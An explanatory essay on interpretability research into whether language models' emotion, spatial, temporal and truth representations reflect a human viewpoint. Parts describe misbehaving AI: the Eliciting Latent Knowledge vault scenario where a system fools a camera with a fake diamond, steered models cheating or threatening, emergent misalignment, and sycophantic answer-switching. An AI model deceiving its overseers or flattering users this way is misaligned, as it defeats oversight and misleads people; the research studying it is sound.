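Claude Sonnet 4.5's extensive training as an assistant might have produced this arrangement. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, therefore repeated the procedure on the base model Gemma 2 27B, with new stories from Claude. The correlations were 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal. Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated, because it appeared as a separate dimension only in later layers and only when all 171 emotions were included. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* reports valence correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83 in two other open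 models. It seems that a model can learn how pleasant different emotions are by predicting text, without assistant training.

Some of this may be fairly shallow, because Hollowell found a correlation of 0.48 with valence in the fixed vectors that Gemma assigns to words before taking context into account, although arousal was mostly missing from them. The directions also located emotion imprecisely within a text. In other documents, they generally responded to emotional passages, but about half peaked on a numeral, a punctuation mark, a space or a word like "the". Sixteen directions for varieties of fear behaved like a single detector for racing hearts, peaking on many of the same passages.

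All these directions came from stories by AI models, so they might represent emotion as it appears in AI-written fiction. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) instead used texts with human emotion labels to find eight directions in two small Qwen models. A probe using only these directions distinguished positive tweets from negative ones about 89% of the time in one model and 91% in the other.

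Khan and colleagues then removed the emotion directions from the activations and asked the models to classify the tweets. As a control, they removed random directions instead, scaling the changes so that both were the same size. Removing the emotion directions lowered accuracy more than removing random ones did, by 2.4 percentage points in the smaller model and 1.1 points in the larger one. On film reviews, the difference was under 0.7 points in both models and could have been due to chance. The models seem to use the emotion directions a little when they classify tweets, but the effect might come from a general distinction between good and bad that these directions share. Khan and colleagues conclude that they have not found a mechanism specific to emotion.

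### Whose emotions they are

A direction that researchers label "afraid" might represent the emotion people call fear, one particular character's fear, or a model state that has some other role.

The emotion directions do not seem to belong to a particular character. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) notes that the same representation is active when Claude processes a fictional character's situation, the user's or its own. Sofroniew and colleagues also tried to build a probe for a character's lasting emotional state. Hollowell reports that this failed, because the passages that activated the probe most had little emotional content. A model must keep track of who is afraid to follow a story, but it may store this in combinations of directions or elsewhere in the network. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that the emotion directions do not give a model a character that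 persists through time.

"Afraid" means the same thing in "the sailor is afraid" and "I am afraid", as a word for a concept should. So, unlike with "left", someone can understand it without taking up anyone's position. If "afraid" depends on a point of view, it must be because only certain kinds of creature can understand it.

A concept of fear is harder to distinguish from a state that functions as fear. Goldenberg's *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) says that emotions affect what people notice and treat as threatening, and prepare them to respond, for example by speeding up decisions. Someone calmly reading about a shipwreck has the concept of fear in mind without being in such a state. Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning that it behaves somewhat like a person experiencing an emotion, and that its representations of emotion concepts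 help cause this behavior.

The steering results fit this description, but a concept alone might explain them. Fiction in a model's training data includes many desperate characters who cheat or make threats. If the model uses its concept of desperation to predict what characters will do, then strengthening that concept while it writes as the assistant could make the assistant act like a desperate character. A better test might be to use cases where the emotion is clearly someone else's. When a user writes that they are terrified, a model that merely represents the user's fear should become more reassuring. If the direction functions as fear in the model, it should also make the model more cautious about unrelated tasks.

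The human label may also be too narrow. Hollowell discusses a study by Han and colleagues, who used the rewards a model received to find a direction for how well things were going for it. This direction lined up almost exactly with the valence of the emotion directions, and was already partly present before the model was trained with rewards. The distinction between "pleasant" and "unpleasant" might therefore be a more general one between things going well and going badly, which any creature with goals could understand. This is probably not true of "embarrassed" or "humiliated", since understanding them requires some grasp of what it is to care how others see you.

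## Left and right, here and now

Imagine a cook who stands at a kitchen counter, facing east. On the counter is a toaster that faces north, and just north of the toaster is a cup. The cook can describe where the cup is in three ways, which linguists call frames of reference:

- *Relative to a viewer:* the cup is to the left of the toaster.
- *Relative to an object:* the cup is in front of the toaster.
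- *Relative to the earth:* the cup is north of the toaster.

If the cook walks round to the other side of the counter, only "left" becomes wrong. If someone turns the toaster round, only "in front of" becomes wrong. If the kitchen is on a boat that turns, only "north" becomes wrong. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) uses sentences like these in eight languages to compare how models handle the three frames.

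Only the viewer's frame of reference depends on where the speaker is. Two cooks on opposite sides of the counter mean the same direction by "north", so their statements can be combined without accounting for where each cook stands, just as two statements of mass can. "In front of the toaster" doesn't depend on where anyone stands either, but a toaster has a front only because of how people use it.

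Speakers differ in which frame they prefer. *Visual Spatial Reasoning* (2022) cites a finding that speakers of Standard Australian English prefer the viewer's frame, while speakers of Aboriginal English prefer the object's. Speakers of Guugu Yimithirr, an Aboriginal language of Queensland, traditionally use compass directions even for things within reach.

Speakers of different languages also use the viewer's frame differently, as Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* A ball has no front of its own. English speakers treat its near side as the front but keep their own left and right. Hausa speakers usually call the far side the front, because they are facing that way themselves. Tamil speakers treat the ball as if it were a person facing them, so the near side is the front and left and right are swapped.

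### The messy shopper

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), John Perry follows a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, and eventually realises that he is that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and looked in his own cart only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

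Words like "I", "here" and "now" are called indexicals, because what they refer to depends on who says them, where and when. The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, and stopped when he realized "I am making a mess". He argues that no neutral description can replace "I" in explaining why he stopped. "John Perry is making a mess" would explain it only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which brings "I" back in. The same goes for "now". A professor who has known all morning that a meeting starts at noon gets up only when he believes that it starts now.

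Two lost hikers could agree with every sentence in their guidebook and still disagree about which lake is in front of them. They are missing knowledge of their own location, not a general fact about the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) compares this to having a complete map without knowing where to put the "you are here" arrow.

Perry does not conclude that there are private facts. Other shoppers can also believe that Perry is making a mess, and any of them could be in the state of mind that people express by saying "I am making a mess". But only Perry can believe that fact by being in that state. This fits Moore's view that any fact can be conveyed from no point of view, since the perspective lies in how someone believes the fact.

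Cappelen and Dever argued in a 2013 book that indexicals are not special in this way, because ordinary names can cause the same trouble. For example, a reporter who wants to interview Superman may ignore Clark Kent, and replacing one name with the other spoils the explanation of her behavior. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, maintained that some indexicals are essential in his original sense. The hikers seem to support him, since they accept all the same sentences, whatever names those sentences contain.

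### A map in whose coordinates?

A language model might represent where places are without representing its own location. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of about 40,000 places through Llama 2, a family of text-only models, and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations. They did the same for places in the United States and New York, and trained probes to predict the dates of historical figures' deaths, works of art and entertainment, and news headlines.

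They tested the probes on names they had not been trained on, using a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. For the largest model, the scores were 0.91 for the world, 0.86 for the United States and 0.36 for New York, and between 0.75 and 0.89 for the dates. The smallest model also seems to use some of this information, because its guess about the decade of a famous song, film or book changed when the researchers fixed the activation of one neuron.

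A probe could do well even if the model had no map. If the activations recorded only which country a place was in, the probe could learn the average latitude and longitude of each country. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained probes on data that left out one country, then tested them on that country. The probes tended to place its locations correctly relative to the rest of the world, but not at the right coordinates. The researchers took this as weak evidence that the model has its own layout and that the probe memorises how to convert it into human coordinates.

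The conversion matters because a linear probe would work about as well with many other grids. If one set of weights gives a place's latitude and another gives its longitude, their sum gives latitude plus longitude, which measures how far north-east the place is on a flat map. Changing the constant in the longitude probe moves the zero line from Greenwich to anywhere else. So the probes' success doesn't show that the model uses latitude and longitude.

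Longitude may be a poor coordinate for a linear probe to predict, because the probe has to put two neighbouring Fijian islands, at 179° east and 179° west, at opposite ends of its scale.

The different grids all keep the same arrangement of places. For example, Lyon is between Paris and Marseille in each of them. The experiments are fairly good evidence that the model represents this arrangement, which doesn't depend on anyone's viewpoint. The researchers supplied the equator and the Greenwich line.

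### Two versions of the current year

To use a timeline as people do, a model also needs a position on it for "now". *The Other Mind* (2025) asked 12 models how similar various years were. For most of the larger models, the best predictor of the similarity ratings was how far each year was from 2025, on a logarithmic scale. The years 2020 and 2015 are 5 and 10 years from 2025, so one distance is twice the other. For 1820 and 1815, the distances are 205 and 210 years, a difference of about 2%, so a model should rate that pair as much more similar. The study used 2025 for every model to keep the comparison simple, so the result suggests that these models judge years from somewhere near the present but doesn't show exactly which year.

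*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can have two versions of "now". One appears in its verb tenses. A model will probably continue "In 1960 there" with "was" or "were", and "In 2040 there" with "will". The researchers defined the model's current year as the first year for which present and future verbs were more likely than past ones. In 13 base models, this was on average within 10 months of the end of the training data.

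The other version is the year a model gives when asked. Base versions of OLMo 2 gave inconsistent answers, averaging between 2011 and 2016. After training on examples of following instructions, they consistently answered 2023.

The researchers had trained a small OLMo 2 model with a stated year in its instructions. They then told it that it was some other year, trying 351 years between 1900 and 2250. The model gave the new year correctly 94.6% of the time, but its tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. When told that it was 1988, for example, it gave the year as 1988 but still favored the past tense for every year before 2022. One larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, always gave the right year and changed its tenses to match for 53% of the years. The other models did this less than 40% of the time. Editing a model's weights could change either the year it stated or the year its tenses implied,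 but not both at once.

Perry mentions Rip Van Winkle, who sleeps for twenty years and wakes up still believing he is a young man. A model's tenses are similarly out of date, because they fit the time when people wrote its training text. The stated year is more like a sentence someone has accepted as true, and Perry's example of the professor shows that accepting a sentence about the time may not be enough to change what a person does.

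### Left and right in pictures

Models that accept pictures get a viewpoint from the camera. Lee and colleagues tested nine of them with a set of tasks called COMFORT. In one task, a red ball moved around a blue ball in steps of 10 degrees, and at each step the researchers asked the models whether the red ball was, for example, in front of the blue ball from the camera's viewpoint. In another, a basketball moved around an object with a front, such as a car, while a person stood nearby. "To the left of the car" could mean left from the viewpoint of the camera, the car or the person.

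The researchers compared the model's probability of answering "yes" with a curve for each possible interpretation. If the ball is at an angle θ from the direction in question, the curve's value is (cos θ + 1)/2, which is 1 at 0 degrees, 0.75 at 60 degrees, 0.5 at 90 degrees and 0 at 180 degrees. They counted the interpretation with the closest curve as the model's preference.

Six of the nine models followed the English convention for the balls and used the camera's left and right for the car. The other three had no clear preference. GPT-4o followed the English convention even when asked in Tamil or Hausa. It scored 78% from the camera's viewpoint, but the models' accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing when the researchers told them to use the car's or the person's viewpoint.

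Lee and colleagues also checked whether each model's answers were consistent. The probabilities a model gives for the ball being to the left and to the right should add up to 1, so answers of 0.8 and 0.7 are off by 0.5. GPT-4o's sums were typically off by about 0.14 for the balls and 0.17 for objects with a front, compared with 0.44 for random answers. The other five models that followed the English convention were slightly more consistent, although three of them were much less accurate.

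Newer models still have trouble with other viewpoints. *LeRF* (Xiao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Terra answered 81% of questions correctly from the camera's view, 56% from the view of someone or something in the picture and 53% from an imagined view. For Claude Sonnet 5 at high effort, the figures were 84%, 48% and 46%. *SpatialSkill* (2026) reports that, on another test, people scored 87.4% on questions about other viewpoints, while the best model tested scored 51.9%. Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026.

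Many of the errors come from using the camera's view. *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (Prunty, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models by showing them a room from above and asking whether a number on the floor was to the left or right of a person. GPT-4o was right 78% of the time when the person faced roughly the same way as the viewer, but 19% when they faced roughly the opposite way. Guessing would give 50%, so in the second case it was mostly reporting the viewer's left and right. When asked how the number looked to the person, o4-mini did best when the two views were nearly the same or nearly opposite. This suggests it used a shortcut for opposite views instead of working out each view.

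*Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 103 models, which were asked what a toy monkey on the far side of a card would see. If the card showed "81", the answer counted as correct was "18", but about 76% of answers repeated the characters as they appeared to the camera. The test may be flawed, because turning the characters upside down is right for a card lying flat between the camera and the monkey, while the paper describes an upright card with the monkey facing its back. From there, the monkey would not see "18". A separate test of rotation avoids this problem, and the 24 models that took it were right only 26% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

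Ambiguous captions in the training data may be part of the problem. "A bag to the left of the man" might mean the photographer's left or the man's, and caption writers rarely specify which. *Allocentric Perceiver* (2026) suggests that this ambiguity explains why removing the picture lowered one model's accuracy by almost 15 percentage points on questions about the camera's view, but raised it by about 1 point on questions about other views. The picture apparently didn't help the model answer questions about those other views.

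Xiao and colleagues trained a model to draw arrows on the picture showing which way is front, left and up for the other viewer. This raised its accuracy from 47% to 54% for viewpoints in the picture and from 45% to 56% for imagined ones. The arrows make the other viewpoint visible from the camera, much as the floor plan shows the wedge of the room that Alice can see. The model can then answer without adopting the other viewer's perspective.

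### Where a model's viewpoint comes from

*On Knowing Who I am* (Perry, 2023) describes the philosopher David Kaplan's account of indexicals. Each has a rule that determines what it refers to in a given context. "I" refers to the speaker, "here" to the place and "now" to the time. A model can learn these rules from text, but *Un-considering Contextual Information* (Oğuz, Bakman and Yaldiz, 2025) found that four models from 2024 had learned them unevenly. The models were good at working out whom "I" referred to in a story, but they nearly always counted "tomorrow" from the narrator's day, even inside a quotation from someone who had spoken on another day.

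A model also needs a context to apply the rules to itself, and the chat format can supply one for "I". The format labels each message as coming from the assistant, the user or the system (the developer's instructions). Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, gave 25 open models identical messages under different labels. In 13 models, the activations distinguished a message with the assistant's label from the same message with other labels. Seven of these models could also identify the message as their own, but none of the 12 models without this distinction could. A model did not need to have written the message to recognise it as its own, so this recognition depended on the label.

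The researchers also tested a guessing game in which the writer of a message announced having chosen a secret number. If the message was labeled as the assistant's, the model should tell the user to guess. If it was labeled as the user's, the model should guess. In models that could play the game, changing a few directions in the activations made them switch roles in some games. As in the supermarket example, the model already had the information about who chose the number, the writer of the message, but its role depended on whether it treated that writer as itself.

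A model can have something that works like a point of view without having a body or a fixed place. A person's "I", "here" and "now" normally go together because a person has one body, in one place at a time, but a model's can come from different sources. Suppose someone sends an assistant a photograph taken in Lima in 2019 and asks what is on the left. "Left" is relative to the camera's view, and "I" comes from the label on the reply. The stated date comes from the developer's instructions, though the verb tenses may still fit the year the training data ended. "Here" might mean Lima, the user's home or the building where the computer is, and if the prompt doesn't settle which, the model may have no "here".

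## Truth, or what people believe to be true

The sentence "bats can see" is true wherever and whenever someone says it, so a model doesn't need a "here" or a "now" to represent that fact. But language models learn about bats from people, many of whom think bats are blind. Researchers have found directions in models' activations, called truth directions, that separate true statements from false ones. Such a direction might track whether a statement is true, but it might instead track whether most people believe it, whether the author of the text would say it, or whether a grader (a person who rates a model's answers during training) would approve of it.

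These properties usually occur together. The table gives some cases where they don't, assuming a grader who can look things up in an encyclopedia.

| Statement | True | Widely believed | The author would say it | A grader would approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France", in an atlas | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Bats are blind", in a zoologist's list of myths | No | Yes | No | No |
| "The Earth is flat", on a flat-Earth forum | No | No | Yes | No |
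| "This long proof is correct", when everyone has missed the error | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A probe trained only on statements like the first could have learned any of the four properties. "Widely believed" need not have perspectival content, since Williams's alien investigators could learn what people believe by studying us. But a model that used wide belief as a test of truth would be limited to our community's point of view, including its mistakes.

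### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this problem for AI systems that know more than the people who train them. In its example, an AI system operates a vault's machinery to protect a diamond. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and people judge whether the result looks good. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might replace the diamond with a fake that looks fine on video. To predict that video, the system would have to represent the swap somewhere.

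The developers could therefore train a second component, a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" from the system's internal state. They would have to train it on cases simple enough for people to label. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that might result:

- A *direct translator* puts what the system represents into human terms. If the system tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag".
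- A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and the plan.

The translator and the simulator give the same answers whenever people judge correctly, so the training examples may not determine which one training produces. Mistakes in the labels favour the simulator. If people mislabel 3 videos out of 1,000, the simulator can match all 1,000 labels, while the translator matches 997.

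### Looking for truth without labels

One way to avoid copying people's mistakes is to use no human labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried this with a method called contrast-consistent search. They wrote out both answers to yes-or-no questions, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They recorded the model's activations for each version, then subtracted the average for all versions with the same answer, so that a probe could not just detect the last word.

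They then trained a linear probe to give each version a probability of being true. If these are p(yes) and p(no), the probe's loss on a question, which training tries to make small, is

(p(yes) − (1 − p(no)))² + (the smaller of p(yes) and p(no))²

The first part penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1. The second penalises sitting on the fence:

0.9 for yes, 0.2 for no: (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2² = 0.05

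0.5 for both: (0.5 − 0.5)² + 0.5² = 0.25

0.9 for both: (0.9 − 0.1)² + 0.9² = 1.45

The loss does not determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so the researchers used whichever gave the higher accuracy. The probes' accuracy averaged 71.2% across five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's outputs (UnifiedQA) fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy did not fall. This suggested that the method could find knowledge inside a model even when the model's output was false.

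Burns and colleagues had argued that few features other than truth would be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can give a perfect score. Suppose someone adds "banana" or "shed" to each question at random, and a probe answers yes after "banana" and no after "shed":

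| Question | Added word | p(yes) | p(no) | Loss | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | banana | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Is Rome in Peru? | banana | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Is ice cold? | shed | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Is the Sun smaller than the Moon? | shed | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |

The probe has zero loss, but it is right only half the time, which is no better than chance. The proof shows only that such a probe could exist, and training might still tend to produce probes that track truth for some other reason. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested this on film reviews, using a model called Chinchilla. The probes' accuracy at telling whether a review was positive dropped to 50%, and many of them detected the word "banana" perfectly.

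In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and included her opinion of each review, which the researchers had chosen at random. The probes mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. In another test, the prompt stated that Alice always gave the wrong topic for texts about companies because she disliked capitalism, but it didn't include her answer for the text being classified. Almost half the probes then gave the wrong topic for texts about companies, as Alice would have.

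The explicit test does not prove that the model represents Alice's opinion as an opinion. As Farquhar and colleagues point out, the probes may have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt. The test for unstated opinions is harder to explain that way. Farquhar and colleagues also expect future methods to have trouble telling the truth from what a character believes, because any coherent set of beliefs satisfies the same rules of consistency as the truth. Representing what many groups believe would help a model predict text from the internet.

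Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label statements so that each label was easy to predict from the others and no two labels contradicted each other. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, this worked as well as training on the correct answers. But it did no better than chance when the "better" of two poems was whichever mentioned the sun, because the model had no reason to connect the sun with quality. The method finds concepts that are already prominent in the model, and truth may not be the most prominent. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, added to maths problems a character who agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. Most of the methods they tested lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy.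 On political claims, most methods sorted statements by political leaning even when prompted to judge accuracy.

### Truth and likelihood

With labels, researchers can choose examples that rule out particular alternative explanations. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) wanted to rule out that probes detect likely text. Truth and likelihood are positively correlated in ordinary statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", but adding "not" reverses the correlation. After "The city of Paris is not in", the Llama 2 model they tested assigned the highest probability of any country to "France", which makes the sentence false. The correlation between truth and likelihood was −0.63 for negated statements about cities and −0.89 for negated translations from Spanish.

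A probe trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones in sets where the true statements were usually unlikely. Probes trained on true and false statements did much better. In the larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers could identify with over 95% accuracy whether a sentence gave the correct meaning of a Spanish word.

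The model also used the information when labeling statements. Marks and Tegmark added a truth direction to its activations for false translations, then had it label the translations true or false. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labeled the false statements true as confidently as it did true ones, the best direction scored 0.85 in a medium-sized model.

So these directions represent more than likelihood. But Marks and Tegmark used simple, undisputed statements and acknowledge that they could not separate "true" from "commonly believed".

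A theory of how truth directions arise makes this gap more worrying. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that systems trained to predict words learn to represent truth because false statements tend to appear together. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat, so a model can predict the second claim better if it represents the first as false.

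Researchers tested this theory by training small networks on pairs of facts, such as the capital of France and Churchill's nationality. In each pair, either both answers were correct or both were random. Suppose that 80% of the pairs are correct. A network that ignores the first answer should always give "British" a probability of about 80%. A network that detects the error when "Rome" follows "the capital of France" can do better by treating the second answer as random too. In one experiment, the network memorised the facts within about 1,000 training steps and developed a truth direction after about 7,500. Llama 3 8B, an ordinary language model, also behaved as the theory predicts. It was about 4.6 times less likely to give a correct answer after false sentences than after true ones.

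In these small networks, however, the "correct" answer was the one that appeared most often in training. If Rome had appeared as the capital of France in most of the training text, the same process would have put Rome on the "true" side. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore describe the truth that language models encode as consistency with most of the training data. Their small networks had no other way to detect an error, but a large model might. For example, it could detect a mismatch between the claim that bats are blind and descriptions of bats finding fruit by sight.

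### The beliefs of self and others

To follow a story, a model has to distinguish what is true in it from what the characters believe. Suppose Alice fills a jug with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk while she is out. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) used stories like this with two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. Linear probes could read both the character's beliefs and those of an all-knowing observer from the models' activations, though they were generally more accurate for the observer. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), steering the models along the directions the probes had found changed their answers about beliefs, even on tasks the probes had not been trained on. Later research found that the representation of the observer's view stayed fairly stable when the prompt was reworded, but the representation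 of the character's beliefs did not.

These results support Farquhar and colleagues' expectation that models represent other people's beliefs. It is less certain that models also represent their own beliefs, as the "self" in the paper's title implies. The all-knowing observer believes whatever is true in the story, and a model can represent that without believing the jug ever existed.

Role-play tests more directly whether a truth direction follows the speaker's beliefs. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras. Darwin, for instance, would probably have accepted that an invisible substance called the aether carries light. The researchers scaled a truth probe so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. After training on 300 answers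 in character, Llama 3.3 70B played Darwin convincingly, but false claims that the character would have believed scored only 0.05 higher on average than before. When someone challenged such a claim, the model defended it 14% of the time.

Deeper training had more effect. A method that also teaches the model to describe itself in character raised the scores by 0.12, and the model defended the claims 62% of the time. The largest change came from a model with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful answers makes a model behave badly in general. This model was not playing a historical figure, but the scores of false statements that denied or excused historical atrocities rose by 0.28.

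A conversation can also change what a model treats as true. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B answered 77.8% of questions about chakras (energy centres in some Indian traditions) correctly without any context, but none correctly after a conversation about chakras. It still answered 95% of general questions correctly. The researchers had tried to find a factuality direction that would keep working even when they told the model to give opposite answers, but which answers it marked as factual still changed with the conversation. This seems different from the role-play result, perhaps because the conversation and the questions were about the same subject. A truth direction may vary with the speaker on the topic being discussed, but not on settled matters.

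### Whether one direction covers every kind of truth

If a direction represents truth, it should separate true statements from false ones on any topic and in any form of sentence. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four small models. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random true statement above a random false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 means it always gets the order wrong.

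In the main model, a probe that had learned from statements like "The city of Paris is in France" scored almost 1 on similar statements from the fourth layer onward, but close to 0 on statements with "not" until about the tenth layer. It may have been detecting whether the city and country go together, which indicates truth only in statements without "not". This problem disappeared in the middle layers. Counting was a more persistent problem. A probe that had learned from lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe that had learned from the longer lists scored 0.82, so the information was present, but along a different direction.

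Other researchers doubt that there is a single truth direction. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) tested 16 models and concluded that common kinds of probe do not find one that transfers reliably. They also found that models do not represent falsehood simply as the reverse of truth, and that models have a separate signal for statements that are neither true nor false.

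*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings with the earlier successes. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues think models have some directions that cover many kinds of truth and others that cover only one. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes transferred well among definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics, and a probe trained on all their datasets together worked on all of them. But steering along the most general directions slightly worsened the model's answers, while steering along narrower ones improved them, so the model may not rely on the general directions when it answers.

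The probes failed when truth conflicted with what the user thought. Ying and colleagues asked the model science questions, then asked again after the user claimed expertise, such as a PhD in mathematics, and suggested an answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. Probes for ordinary truth barely detected these lies, scoring about 0.55. The equivalent probes did better in the base model (0.74) than in the chat model (0.62), so chat training seems to separate pleasing the user from other kinds of falsehood. Another explanation is that the model sometimes believed the user. Deferring to someone with a PhD is often reasonable, and switching for that reason would not be lying.

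### Where people are commonly wrong

Misconceptions are the best available test of whether truth directions follow fact or consensus. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters. On questions designed to bring out misconceptions, probes distinguished right answers from wrong ones far better than the models did when asked how likely an answer was to be true. On standard questions, the two methods did about equally well. A model can therefore repeat a popular mistake even though its activations contain information that the answer is wrong. Wen and colleagues' result on TruthfulQA supports the same conclusion more strongly, because their method had no correct answers to learn from. If popularity had been the most prominent property of the statements, the method should have labelled the myths as true.

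The historical claims give a less clear result. Figures from Sturgeon and colleagues imply that claims like the one about the aether already scored about 0.38 before the training in character, on the scale where the average false statement scores 0. The probe may have scored them higher because people once believed them, or because they are subtler than "Hanoi is in Poland". Claims accepted both then and now scored 0.86 after the training.

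Today's models generally seem to distinguish truth from popular belief fairly well. But the tests of this take their "correct" answers from experts and reference works, and the training data includes writing by such experts. People who study bats, for example, know that bats can see, and their writing often notes that many people think otherwise. A direction that represented "what well-informed people say" rather than truth would therefore pass every one of these tests.

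### Questions nobody can check yet

A direction that makes mistakes may still represent truth, just as a thermometer that reads two degrees too high still measures temperature. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) suggests that truth probes follow a model's own judgement, which may be wrong, and finds that they help predict whether the model will take back an answer. The pattern of mistakes therefore helps more than their number in telling whether a direction represents truth or human belief. A direction for human belief should make mistakes where people do, while one for truth should make them where the model lacks evidence, whatever people think.

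Researchers could look for this pattern by hiding evidence from the people who provide the labels. *ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center, considers two worlds that look identical on camera. In one, a diamond is safe, and in the other, a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. A human simulator must give the same answer in both, since a person would see the same video, but a direct translator can give different answers. Researchers could stage such pairs, but training a reporter on the researchers' knowledge might just produce a simulator of the researchers.

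A test based on dates would avoid this problem. Before the 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, but later research showed that bacteria cause many of them. Researchers could train a model only on text from before the discovery, find its truth direction using questions that were already settled, and see where the two explanations fall along that direction.

A probe could be right where experts were wrong once by luck, so researchers would need to test it on many disputed claims. These should include claims the experts got right, because a probe that always gave the opposite of the expert view would do very well on a list of their mistakes. Suppose experts were right about 150 of 200 disputed claims. A probe that copied them would score 75% and miss all 50 of their errors. If the probe instead got 140 of those 150 claims right and 30 of the other 50, it would score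 85%, which copying the consensus could not explain. It might still be matching the views of a well-informed minority, so the most useful cases would be those where nobody had yet proposed the right answer.

Even then, the result would cover only questions that people eventually settled. Open questions may need longer chains of reasoning, and the probes that Poulis and colleagues tested failed when the lists grew from two cities to five. The researchers could detect the failure because they knew where the cities were. Canavan and colleagues warn that without correct answers to compare against, a method could fail in the same way unnoticed.

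## The viewpoint of a language, a culture or a developer

The people whose writing trains language models are not a representative sample of humanity. About 90% of the training text for Llama 2 was in English, and about 0.13% was in Chinese. If a model's concepts reflect a human point of view, it might be the view of English speakers, one culture or the company that trained the model.

Llama 2 can still answer in Chinese. It might do this with separate Chinese concepts, with concepts that all its languages share, or with English concepts that it translates at the end.

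### Reading words from the middle of a network

To choose its next token, a language model multiplies the activations from its last layer by a fixed table of weights. This gives a score for every token in its vocabulary, which the model converts into a probability. Earlier layers produce the same number of activations, so researchers can apply the same table to them and see which token scores highest. They call this the logit lens.

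Suppose a model is translating the French word "fleur" into Chinese and has three activations per layer. The table gives "flower" the weights (2, 1, 0) and its Chinese equivalent, "花", the weights (2, 0, 1). The activations are (5, 2, 0) in a middle layer and (5, 0, 3) in the last one:

middle layer: "flower" scores (2 × 5) + (1 × 2) = 12, and "花" scores (2 × 5) + (1 × 0) = 10

last layer: "flower" scores (2 × 5) + (1 × 0) = 10, and "花" scores (2 × 5) + (1 × 3) = 13

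If the vocabulary contained only these two words, the lens would give "flower" 88% in the middle layer and "花" 95% in the last.

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in Llama 2. They gave the model four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word. In the first half of the layers, the lens gave almost no probability to the right Chinese word or its English equivalent. The English word's probability then rose sharply around the middle, and the Chinese word's probability overtook it only near the end. The same thing happened when the model had to fill a gap in a Chinese sentence, a task that requires no translation.

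Wendler and colleagues proposed that the middle layers use concepts that aren't words in any language but are closer to English than to other languages. On this account, the model doesn't translate everything into English, work out the answer and translate it back. In the example above, the first and largest activation supports both words equally, and the lens shows "flower" because of the smaller second activation. Because the lens can only produce tokens, even a slight lean towards English can make a mostly neutral state look English.

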